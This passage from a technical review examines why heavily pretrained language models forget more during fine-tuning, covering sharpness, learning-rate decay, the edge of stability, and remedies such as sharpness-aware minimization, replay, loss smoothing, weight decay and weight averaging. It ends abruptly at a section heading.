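The better-pretrained model also starts with a lower loss, 0.01 compared with 0.25 at μ = 0.5. Its loss stays lower if fine-tuning is very short, and both models reach zero loss if fine-tuning is long enough. More pretraining hurts only at intermediate lengths, when the weaker model has learned the direction and the stronger one has not. Unlike Springer and colleagues' theorem, this result doesn't require the two tasks to conflict.

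The delay also depends on the form of the task. With ReLU, a little pretraining (μ up to about 0.2) slightly shortens the search, but more pretraining lengthens it. For some strongly nonlinear functions, the search never ends at a certain value of μ. Training first on the squares of the correct answers and then on the answers themselves prevents this.

Nwemadji and colleagues also tested the prediction on small image models. They pretrained a model to recognise handwritten letters, then used low-rank updates to teach it to classify pictures of clothing. Three successive checkpoints scored 87.5%, 91.1% and 93.3% on letters, and 79.0%, 80.2% and 77.5% on clothing after 100 passes through the clothing data. The middle checkpoint was therefore the best starting point. When they pretrained on photographs of objects and fine-tuned on house numbers, accuracy on house numbers fell from 40.3% to 35.6%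 as pretraining went on. These falls are larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy on house numbers was poor at every checkpoint. Because the updates were low-rank and the pretrained weights were frozen, the experiments don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, would be delayed in the same way.

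## Sharpness measurements and the case for the learning-rate schedule as the cause

Kumar and colleagues speculated that the loss gets steeper around a model's weights during pretraining. If so, a weight change of the same size does more damage later in the run. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion measure the steepness and conclude that the falling learning rate, and not the token budget alone, drives overtraining. If they are right, part of the harm that Springer and colleagues attributed to extra text comes from lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining.

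### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss is ½λx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the sharpness. Moving the weight 0.1 away from its best value raises the loss by 0.05 if λ is 10 and by 0.2 if λ is 40. A real model has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. This curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

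Each step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope λx from x, where η is the learning rate, so x becomes (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1 and a sharpness λ of 15, a distance of 1 becomes −0.5 and then 0.25, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, the distance becomes −1.5 and then 2.25, so the weight moves further away each time. The threshold between converging and diverging is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here.

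*Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that classical analyses assume training stays on the safe side of this border because the loss then falls at every step. However, in the experiments of *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which computed each step from the whole dataset, the sharpness of real networks rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the state that follows it the edge of stability.

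The learning rate therefore sets a ceiling on sharpness. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 20 to 200, and cutting it to zero removes the ceiling. Sharpness then rises only if further training steps push it up.

Language models differ from this setting in two ways. Each step uses only a small batch of text, and Adam-type optimisers rescale the step for every weight. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/η as universal only for training on the full dataset, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions of the threshold for other cases. For Adam with weight decay, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit

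(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ sets how much of its earlier updates Adam carries forward. With the common values η = 0.0003, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the limit is about 127,000. At a tenth of that learning rate it is about 1.27 million. Weight decay hardly affects it.

This limit applies to sharpness after Adam's rescaling. The unscaled sharpness could in principle keep rising at a constant learning rate, because Adam can compensate by taking smaller steps for the affected weights.

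Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the predicted limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose as the learning rate decayed. For OLMo-2-7B, the Hessian would take too much compute to calculate, so they looked for the smallest step in the current update direction that would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the model. By this measure, sharpness dropped early and then rose for the rest of pretraining. But OLMo-2-7B's learning rate also fell throughout, so the result fits both the schedule explanation and the token explanation.

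### The same fine-tuning loss, with different amounts of forgetting

Rofin and colleagues began with fine-tuning, where the learning rate is easier to control. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. The rate stayed constant after a short warmup, and each run continued until the model stopped improving on validation data or reached 30,000 steps. They then compared runs at the same training loss and measured general ability by average accuracy on six tests.

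Every run lost some general ability. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lost more. Fine-tuning on Tülu 3, an instruction dataset, gave similar results, though most of the forgetting happened early and the scores then stayed roughly level.

Rofin and colleagues compared the models' internal values before and after fine-tuning. At a given layer, they found the directions in which these values vary most, then measured the angles between the old set of directions and the new one. For example, a flat floor and a ramp that slopes at 30 degrees share one direction, along the bottom edge of the ramp, and differ by 30 degrees in the other, so the average angle is 15 degrees. An average of zero means that the model still uses the same main directions. At equal training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the directions further. For Gemma 3, a separate measure based on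 individual features inside the model agreed almost perfectly with the angles.

They explain this by looking at single steps. Along each of the first 100 updates, the rotation grew in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly because large steps approach or overshoot the lowest point. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 2 units and a half step lowers it by 1.5. Lowering the loss by 6 then takes three full steps or four half steps. If a full step rotates the features by 1 unit, the three full steps rotate them by 3 units and the four half steps by 2.

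Greater sharpness has a similar effect to a higher learning rate, because the behavior in the one-weight example depends on their product, ηλ. Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning rate fixed and used checkpoints from later in pretraining, which are sharper. Each step then rotated the features more and was more likely to overshoot. Later checkpoints have also been trained on more text, so this comparison alone can't show that sharpness is responsible.

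### A network where the path decides what survives

The same pattern appears in a much simpler network, whose output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs. Each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. Rofin and colleagues gave the network pretrained features and then trained it on a task that uses some of those features and some new ones. There were fewer training examples than inputs, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser's path determined which one the network reached.

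The network learned the new task equally well with small and large steps, but it kept most of the features that only pretraining had used when the steps were small and lost many of them when the steps were large. In two runs with the same step size but different initial sharpness, the run that spent longer in sharp regions forgot more.

Here the learning rate can change what fine-tuning eventually erases, unlike in the linear network of Springer and colleagues, where the new task fixed the final size of every learned feature. But in both, losing a feature only wastes the pretraining that taught it, so this effect doesn't explain catastrophic overtraining.

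### Sharpness over the course of pretraining

For models with billions of parameters, Rofin and colleagues needed a substitute for the Hessian. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and measured how much the model's predictions changed on about 4,000 texts. For small independent noise, the expected rise in loss depends on the sum of the curvature over all directions, so this measure is closer to the average curvature than to the curvature in the steepest direction. They checked it on a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, for which they could also calculate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and the curves for the two measures followed each other closely.

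The procedure is close to the noise test of Springer and colleagues, so a rise in this measure is another observation of progressive sensitivity, in much larger models, and doesn't independently explain that sensitivity. The measure is useful because it shows when the rise happens.

Sharpness rose during pretraining in the five models with published checkpoints. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, used warmup-stable-decay schedules. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each at fixed learning rates. Forgetting rose suddenly at the same point in pretraining, as did the rotation of features in the layers they examined.

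The timing of the surge is the best evidence for the schedule explanation. Developers choose when to lower the learning rate, so that timing doesn't depend on how saturated or sharp the model has become. The long plateau before the surge is hard to explain by tokens per parameter alone. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same timing in the damage from 4-bit rounding, which is hard to explain that way too.

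### What remains of the capacity explanation

The fine-tuning experiment weakens the idea that forgetting depends only on capacity. Each of the four models started every run with the same parameters and stored knowledge, and the runs reached the same training loss, but the amount forgotten still differed between runs. Limited capacity may set a minimum amount of forgetting, since even the gentlest runs lost some ability, but the learning rate determines how much more a model forgets.

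Saturation can account for SmolLM3's plateau more easily than for the surge. A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that lowering the learning rate packs more information into the weights, since it quickly lowers the pretraining loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens, and the model with a constant learning rate ended with a loss 0.071 higher than the best model with decay. Lowering the loss by that much with more text instead would take about ten times as many tokens, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula.

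On this view, a model becomes more fragile as it fits its pretraining data better, whether the better fit comes from more text or from learning-rate decay. This would explain the surge in SmolLM3. However, models that reached the same pretraining loss with a sharpness-reducing optimiser forgot less, which suggests that fit is not the complete explanation.

### The limits that Rofin and colleagues acknowledge

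Rofin and colleagues say their evidence linking decay to sharpness is correlational, so they cannot strictly claim causation. They also acknowledge that most of their models are small and that they didn't study performance on new requests.

To test causation, they trained two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint from late in pretraining for another 2,000 steps. One copy kept a constant learning rate of 0.0002. The other kept that rate for 1,000 steps, then decayed it linearly to zero. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second copy, but the two curves were similar, and sharpness seemed to fall slightly in both.

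Rofin and colleagues suggest that the different training text may have affected the result or that 2,000 steps was too short. The second explanation is plausible because, at 2 million tokens per step, the decay covered only 2 billion tokens, whereas the original decay covered about a trillion. If sharpness needs time to rise after the ceiling lifts, a decay 500 times shorter might leave it almost unchanged. In that case, a low learning rate isn't enough. The model also has to train on a lot of text while the rate is low, so the schedule and the token count may act together.

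### Do Springer and colleagues' small models answer the objection?

Springer and colleagues found that the small models they pretrained on more tokens were more fragile. All of these models ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate can't explain the difference.

The time spent at low learning rates might still be the cause, since the longest runs spent the most steps there. If sharpness climbs gradually after the ceiling on sharpness lifts, those runs would end up sharper. The result is therefore consistent with either cause.

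In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while holding the token budget fixed. Three of them also worked on the original overtraining study. They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter) and fine-tuned them on computer code. One set of runs used warmup-stable-decay schedules that all fell to 10% of the peak rate, but the decay took up a different share of training in each. Shorter decays gave a better trade-off between learning the new task and remembering web text. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training or about 10 billion tokens, gave the best trade-off, while a 20% decay gave the lowest pretraining loss.

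These runs had the same model size, number of tokens and final learning rate, but their fragility differed, so tokens per parameter can't be the only cause. In another set of runs with 192 billion tokens, higher peak learning rates also improved the trade-off, even when they made the pretraining loss worse.

Watts and colleagues also varied the token budget from 4 to 192 billion and found that models trained with the standard optimiser became more fragile as it grew. This sweep used cosine schedules, in which the time at low learning rates grows in proportion to the run, so, like the earlier small-model experiments, it can't separate the effect of the token budget from that of the schedule. That would take runs with different token budgets and a decay of the same length in steps. The closest are the runs by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues in which the decay started at different points. In those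 runs, the damage from quantization didn't depend on the token count, though they stopped at 625 tokens per parameter.

### How much of the forgetting does sharpness explain?

Watts and colleagues checked the link between sharpness and forgetting with a formula:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of that movement. If κ doubles, moving the weights about 29% less causes the same forgetting.

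In the 60-million-parameter models, κ rose with the token budget and fell as the peak pretraining learning rate increased, as the formula requires. However, the formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning. Its estimates were close for short pretraining runs, though they became less accurate with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. Sharpness therefore helps rank these models, but it gives a poor estimate of the damage in the most overtrained ones, which are of most interest.

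The direction of the fine-tuning update matters as well as the overall sharpness. Kalra and colleagues calculated updates for OLMo-2-7B from different mixtures of mathematics and web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times sharper along the update than the losses on the other tasks they measured. Adding more web text reduced this. A single sharpness value for a model can't show these differences between fine-tuning datasets.

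### A token effect at a constant learning rate

Yano and colleagues pretrained models with the Llama 3.2 1B design on 350 billion or 2 trillion tokens, about 285 or 1,630 per parameter. They never lowered the learning rate for some of these models, which offers another way to separate the two causes. They then fine-tuned each model on Tülu 3 at the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

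At both pretraining lengths, the constant learning rate gave the worst pretraining loss but the best average score after fine-tuning. It beat the best decaying schedule by only 0.3 points at 350 billion tokens and 0.7 at 2 trillion. At 350 billion tokens, models trained with a decaying rate were also two to three times sharper, measured by the sum of curvature over all directions. Sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71, though with only seven models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

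Yano and colleagues compare schedules within each budget, but comparing the same schedule across budgets is more relevant to overtraining. The scores before fine-tuning are averages over seven general tests, and MMLU is the set of exam questions introduced earlier. The three schedules with decay end at 10% of the peak learning rate.

| Schedule | Before fine-tuning, 350B | Before fine-tuning, 2T | MMLU after fine-tuning, 350B | MMLU after fine-tuning, 2T |
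|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 58.0 | 60.7 | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| Constant, then decay | 58.2 | 62.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| Linear decay | 57.7 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Cosine decay | 59.6 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 |

More pretraining improved every base model but lowered every fine-tuned model's MMLU score, by 1.4 points with a constant learning rate and by 1.6 to 3.0 points with decay. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, also fell under all four schedules, and most under the constant one. The longer-pretrained models did worse after fine-tuning even though their best fine-tuning learning rates were mostly lower, which should have made their weights change less.

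This looks like an effect of token count that remains when the learning rate never falls, but the longer runs also used batches four times as large at the same peak rate, and larger batches may themselves lead to sharper weights. The loss reported for the constant schedule is also higher at 2 trillion tokens (2.625) than at 350 billion (2.431), although the base model's test scores improved, so something else about the two set-ups probably differs. Yano and colleagues didn't report MMLU before fine-tuning for these models, so it's unclear how much of each drop is forgetting. Each figure also comes from one pretraining run. With about 14,000 questions, the sampling error on MMLU is only about 0.4 points, but nobody has measured how much results vary between runs.

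## Experiments that change how models are pretrained or fine-tuned

The evidence linking fragility to sharpness is mostly correlational. A stronger test is to change one part of pretraining or fine-tuning and see whether the model forgets less, and several groups have done this. Their results also help separate the candidate causes. If a change reduces forgetting while model size and token count stay the same, those two numbers can't fully determine how much a model forgets.

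### Training for flatter weights

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for weights whose surroundings also have a low loss. Each training step has two parts:

1. Move the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and calculate the gradient there.
2. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

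In effect, SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 2.00 and a sharpness of 10, and another has a loss of 1.99 and a sharpness of 40. Ordinary training favours the second because its loss is lower. With ρ at 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the worst nearby loss is about 2.01 for the first and 2.04 for the second, so SAM favours the first. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

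They compared SAM with AdamW on models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. In their main example, a 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens of web text (3,200 per parameter) and then fine-tuned on code. When the two versions were compared at the same loss on code, loss on web text had risen by 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM's advantage grew with the token budget. It was smallest for the instruction dataset Tülu 3, probably because that dataset is closest to web text.

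SAM often gave a slightly worse pretraining loss, so it might have acted like a shorter pretraining run. Watts and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On code, music and mathematics, the AdamW models began to forget more once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving up to the largest budget tested. If pretraining loss is a fair guide to how much a model has stored, the models in each comparison were about equally saturated, so saturation alone can't explain the difference in forgetting.

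Lower peak learning rates, as well as extra text, may explain why the AdamW models grew more fragile. Watts and colleagues found that lower peaks make models more fragile, and they chose each model's peak to minimise pretraining loss. For the 60-million-parameter model, the best peak fell from 0.001 at 200 tokens per parameter to 0.0003 at 3,200. Their comparison of SAM with AdamW avoids this problem because both optimisers used the same peak at each token budget.

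SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding. For the 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM, compared with 0.14 with AdamW. At the largest budgets, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* reports a much weaker effect on Pythia-70M, where rounding raised perplexity by 11.1% with AdamW and by about 10.4% with sharpness-aware versions of it. Sharpness-aware training helped Muon by a similar amount and didn't help plain gradient descent. The two studies used different models and training recipes, so it isn't clear why one found a much larger benefit.

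### Flattening a model that is already overtrained

Using SAM throughout pretraining would be too expensive for most developers. Watts and colleagues therefore used it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the cost.

They then applied the idea to OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters despite its name. They started from the checkpoint released at 4 trillion tokens, or about 2,700 per parameter, and trained two copies for another 50 billion tokens each. This was mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller mixture of selected data. One copy followed the developers' recipe, and the other used SAM instead of AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy averaged 42.9 on ten general tests and the AdamW copy averaged 43.2.

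After fine-tuning to the same loss on the new task, the SAM copy had forgotten 31% less with MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22% less with another mathematics dataset and 35% less with Tülu 3. Rounding to 4 bits degraded it 40% less. The results for a music dataset are unclear because the paper's conclusion reports no improvement in forgetting there, while its results section describes the SAM copy as more robust on all four datasets.

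This is some of the best evidence that developers can reduce the fragility of a heavily overtrained model. The two copies had the same size, token count and learning-rate schedule, and nearly the same ability before fine-tuning. The extra compute was also small, because the 50 billion tokens are only about 1.2% of the model's total training. But about two-thirds of the forgetting remained, and each copy came from a single mid-training run. SAM may also change more than a model's sharpness, so the experiment doesn't prove that sharpness was the cause.

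### Keeping the learning rate high

A developer can also avoid sharp weights by never lowering the learning rate, which takes no extra computing. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Yano and colleagues, this improved the average score after fine-tuning by less than a point. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate, its pretraining loss was 0.127 higher than with the best decaying schedule. Its score was 0.8 points lower before fine-tuning but 1.1 points higher afterward.

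The advantage of a constant learning rate persisted after mid-training. When the rate stayed constant through both pretraining and mid-training, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the best alternative by 0.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model did so by 1.1. The gap was 1.4 points for a 1-billion-parameter model given 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 500 billion of mid-training. Keeping the rate constant in mid-training also helped models whose pretraining had already ended with decay.

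These results weakly support the learning-rate explanation. The gaps are only about one point, and a higher score after fine-tuning could mean the model forgot less or learned more. MMLU scores after fine-tuning also fell with longer pretraining even at a constant learning rate.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights at every training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual λ of 0.1, that is 0.004% per step. Weight growth is one proposed cause of plasticity loss, so stronger decay should help if that explanation is right.

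Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, mostly at 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets covering reasoning, common sense and safety. At 20 tokens per parameter, weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest pretraining loss, and 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Developers who use a lower value could therefore improve both pretraining loss and fine-tuned reasoning by raising it.

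The two goals came apart when they trained OLMo-2-1B on 140 tokens per parameter.

| Weight decay (λ) | Pretraining loss | Average on five general tests before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% |

The default λ gave the best pretrained model, but both higher values gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and 0.3 gave the best results. The runs at 20 and 140 tokens per parameter aren't cleanly comparable, because the longer runs also used a different learning-rate schedule. Han and colleagues took the model with the default λ from another project and trained the other versions themselves.

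In these experiments, stronger weight decay mainly helped models learn new tasks rather than retain earlier abilities. Han and colleagues also measured how scores on the five general tests changed during fine-tuning, and the models that learned the new tasks better sometimes lost more of their earlier ability. Stronger decay therefore seems to remedy loss of plasticity but not the alignment tax. It may still help with quantization, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that it reduced the damage.

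It is uncertain why stronger decay helps. Models trained with it had a smaller gap between their loss on training text and on new text, so they had memorised fewer details of particular passages. A λ of 1.0 also roughly halved the number of independent patterns in the matrices that direct attention. Han and colleagues describe these links as correlational. They also warn that in heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than greater plasticity. Their longest run used 140 tokens per parameter, far below the 2,100 at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

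### Showing a model its fine-tuning data early

Two models can perform a new skill equally well but store it in different ways, and one may lose it more easily. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this with three stages of training, most of them on a 135-million-parameter model:

1. Pretrain the model on about 10 billion tokens of web text (74 per parameter), in some runs mixing in part of the data for the next stage.
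2. Post-train it on a specialised dataset, such as text about music, until it stops improving.
3. Fine-tune it on a different dataset, such as text about chemistry, for 200 million tokens, and measure how much of the specialised skill survives.

The third stage simulates a customer adapting a finished model. The specialised dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so a full copy was at most 3% of the pretraining text.

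Immediately after post-training, models trained on the music data during pretraining performed no better on it than models that were not. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with music data in pretraining retained more of it, and the benefit grew with the share of music data used in pretraining.

Those models had seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each model saw the data exactly once, partly in pretraining and partly in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. Splitting the data between the two stages gave the best result overall.

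Models with the same architecture and almost the same token count forgot different amounts, so a model's size and its ratio of tokens to parameters don't fully determine what it loses. Feng and colleagues theorise that early exposure lets a model store the skill in specialised features that later training disturbs less. Across four combinations of datasets, early exposure also helped the models keep more of their performance on web text, a measure closer to the alignment tax. The same pattern held in a 1-billion-parameter model. But the 135-million-parameter model was not heavily overtrained, and the method requires the developer to have the post-training data before pretraining begins.

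### Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model can't change how it was pretrained, but they can mix general text into the fine-tuning data, which researchers call replay. Replay is usually used to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also help a model learn the new task.

The models had 150 million parameters and trained for 4 billion tokens in total (27 per parameter), of which only 4 million came from the new domain. Any general text replayed during fine-tuning was offset by shorter pretraining, so no model trained for longer in total. Replay's data efficiency, meaning how many times as much new-task data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss, was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

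Replay helped most when the new domain was missing from pretraining. In the code experiments, it no longer helped when three-quarters of the new data had already appeared during pretraining. Early exposure and replay may therefore work partly in the same way, by making the switch between datasets less abrupt.

Kotha and Liang also compared separate fine-tuning with a single continuous schedule, in which the new data was added at the end of pretraining and the learning rate fell only over the last 10% of training. The continuous schedule was 2.8 times as data-efficient for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. They think this is probably because continuous training doesn't reset the optimiser or warm up the learning rate a second time, and they ask developers to release the checkpoint from just before the learning rate falls. The result suggests that a model whose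 learning rate has already decayed is a poor starting point for further learning, even with little overtraining.

They also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which Meta pretrained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Since Meta's pretraining data isn't public, they replayed similar text. Replay improved accuracy on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5%. When they trained the model on 200 million tokens of Basque, replay raised its accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by 2%. This shows that replay can help an overtrained model learn, but they didn't measure forgetting or compare checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

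### Changing the training objective gradually

The OLMo-1B experiments of Patil and colleagues directly test whether a better fine-tuning procedure can rescue an overtrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from web text to instructions. Their method, loss smoothing, instead trains on a weighted combination:

loss = (1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · fine-tuning loss

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, after which fine-tuning continues as usual. If the transition takes 1,000 steps, web text still has 75% of the weight at step 250. The experiment compared this schedule with ordinary fine-tuning and with replay at a constant share, using three learning rates and three random seeds for each method.

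Smoothing and replay both reduced the decline at later checkpoints, and with smoothing the scores held steady or rose. Both methods also kept strong instruction-following scores when Patil and colleagues chose the learning rate that was best for following instructions. When they chose the rate that was best for general ability, both methods matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the general tests.

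These results make it unlikely that OLMo-1B is saturated in the strict sense of having no room in its weights for both general knowledge and instruction following. If it were, no change in the order of training could have preserved both. But Marek and colleagues' overtrained model couldn't do well on both English and Spanish, even with a penalty on forgetting. That model had only 6 million parameters and was learning a whole language, so capacity may limit very small models but not a 1-billion-parameter model learning a style of answering.

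Smoothing leaves the starting weights as sharp as before, so it doesn't test the sharpness explanation directly. It shows that the path of fine-tuning affects how much damage a sharp starting point causes. Replay and smoothing also train the model to remember web text, which should reduce forgetting whatever makes the model fragile. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the SAM experiments, which used ordinary fine-tuning and changed only the starting model.

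An experiment on an image model gives clearer numbers. Patil and colleagues took a model pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on pictures in other styles:

| Method | Accuracy on the new pictures | Accuracy kept on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% |
| Replay for the first 5% of fine-tuning | 76.1% | 51.5% |
| Replay throughout | 76.2% | 83.9% |

Replay preserved most of the old ability without hurting performance on the new task, and even a short period of replay at the start made a large difference. But this model and task are very different from a language model learning to follow instructions.

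Both methods need the original pretraining data or a good substitute, and extra compute to process it. Developers also have to choose how long the transition lasts, because in Patil and colleagues' smaller image experiments, extending it over all of training made models worse at the new task.

### Smaller fine-tuning learning rates

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy because it needs no extra data and no change to pretraining. When Kim and colleagues trained the final OLMo-1B checkpoint on medical text, it forgot 69% less at a rate of 0.0001 than at 0.001, and learned more of the new facts. But even at the lower rate, models became more fragile with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues also found that reducing the rate below the best one for a task made the model worse at that task.

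Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each small model at up to 43 learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01, and compared models at the same loss on the new task. The models pretrained with AdamW forgot more than the flatter models pretrained with SAM, even though the comparison allowed for a low learning rate wherever one helped.

### Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning

All the fine-tuning of language models described above is supervised. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model already gave those answers some probability, learning them might require smaller changes and cause less forgetting.

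The experiments above don't test this idea on overtrained models. Watts and colleagues list reinforcement learning and preference training as open questions, and Yano and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. Developers normally use several of these methods in sequence, so a finished assistant may lose a different amount of performance than a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning. A useful experiment would be to train the same OLMo-1B checkpoints with both methods to equal performance on a new task and check whether the later checkpoints still lose more.

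### How the remedies compare

Researchers have tested SAM, loss smoothing, replay and small learning rates on models above 2,100 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. Yano and colleagues tested a constant learning rate close to that ratio, at about 1,630 after pretraining and 2,000 after mid-training. Han and colleagues' weight decay and Feng and colleagues' early exposure have not been tested at such ratios. Only some of the studies measured forgetting, so the table marks those that measured something else.

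| Remedy and study | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Forgetting avoided | Cost to the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout pretraining (Watts and colleagues) | 60M | 3,200 | 80% on code | None, compared at equal new-task loss |
| SAM in mid-training only (Watts and colleagues) | 1.5B | about 2,700 | 22% to 35% on three datasets | None, compared at equal new-task loss |
| Constant learning rate (Yano and colleagues) | 1.2B | about 1,630 | Not measured; average score after fine-tuning 0.7 points higher | None found |
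| Stronger weight decay (Han and colleagues) | 1.5B | 140 | No consistent reduction | None; new tasks improved |
| Early exposure (Feng and colleagues) | 135M | about 74 | More of the post-trained skill kept | Worse right after post-training if the data budget is fixed |
| Replay (Kotha and Liang) | 150M | 27 | Not measured | None; 1.09 to 1.87 times the data efficiency |
| Replay (Kotha and Liang) | 8B | about 1,875 | Not measured | None; accuracy up by 2% to 4.5% |
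| Loss smoothing or constant replay (Patil and colleagues) | 1.2B | up to about 2,580 | Smaller decline at late checkpoints | None found for instruction following |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 (Kim and colleagues) | 1.2B | about 2,580 | 69% on general tests | None; the model learned more |

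## Weight averaging and low-rank updates

Most of the remedies so far require changing pretraining or mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning. Weight averaging needs only the model's weights from before and after post-training, and low-rank updates need only a different way of running the fine-tuning. Both methods restrict how post-training changes the pretrained weights, so they should help a model that small changes can damage.

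### Averaging the weights before and after post-training

The averaged model is

θ = (1 − a)·θ_before + a·θ_after

where a is the share of the post-trained weights. If post-training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, averaging with a = 0.25 sets it to 0.45. This takes no further training, and a developer can try many values of a on the same two models.

Suppose the loss on general text grows with the square of the distance from the original model, and the alignment loss grows with the square of the distance from the post-trained model. An averaged model that is a fraction a of the way from the original to the post-trained model then has a² of the post-trained model's forgetting and (1 − a)² of the alignment loss left to remove.

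| Share of post-trained weights (a) | Alignment gain kept | Forgetting suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last fifth of the path from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights adds 4% of the gain and 36% of the forgetting. These percentages don't depend on how steep the loss bowls are, so they would be the same for a fragile model and a robust one.

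### When the quadratic picture fails

Real models only roughly fit this description. The original model is not exactly at the minimum of its loss, so a small step towards the post-trained weights may improve general ability or harm it straight away. Post-training also usually stops before the alignment loss reaches its minimum.

The damage may not grow with the square of the distance either. The curvature formula that Watts and colleagues tested makes the same assumption, and it overestimated the forgetting in heavily pretrained models. If the damage levels off as the weights move further, moving them only halfway avoids less than 75% of it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified attention model in which forgetting sets in abruptly once the weight change passes a certain size. In that model,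 averaging would help a lot if it brought the change below that size, and very little otherwise.

Averaging two models can fail completely if a loss barrier lies between them. Such barriers are common between models trained separately, because two networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order. *Model Merging* (2026) describes algorithms that reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights seldom need this reordering, and their main difficulty is that the tasks interfere with each other.

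### The first study of averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax

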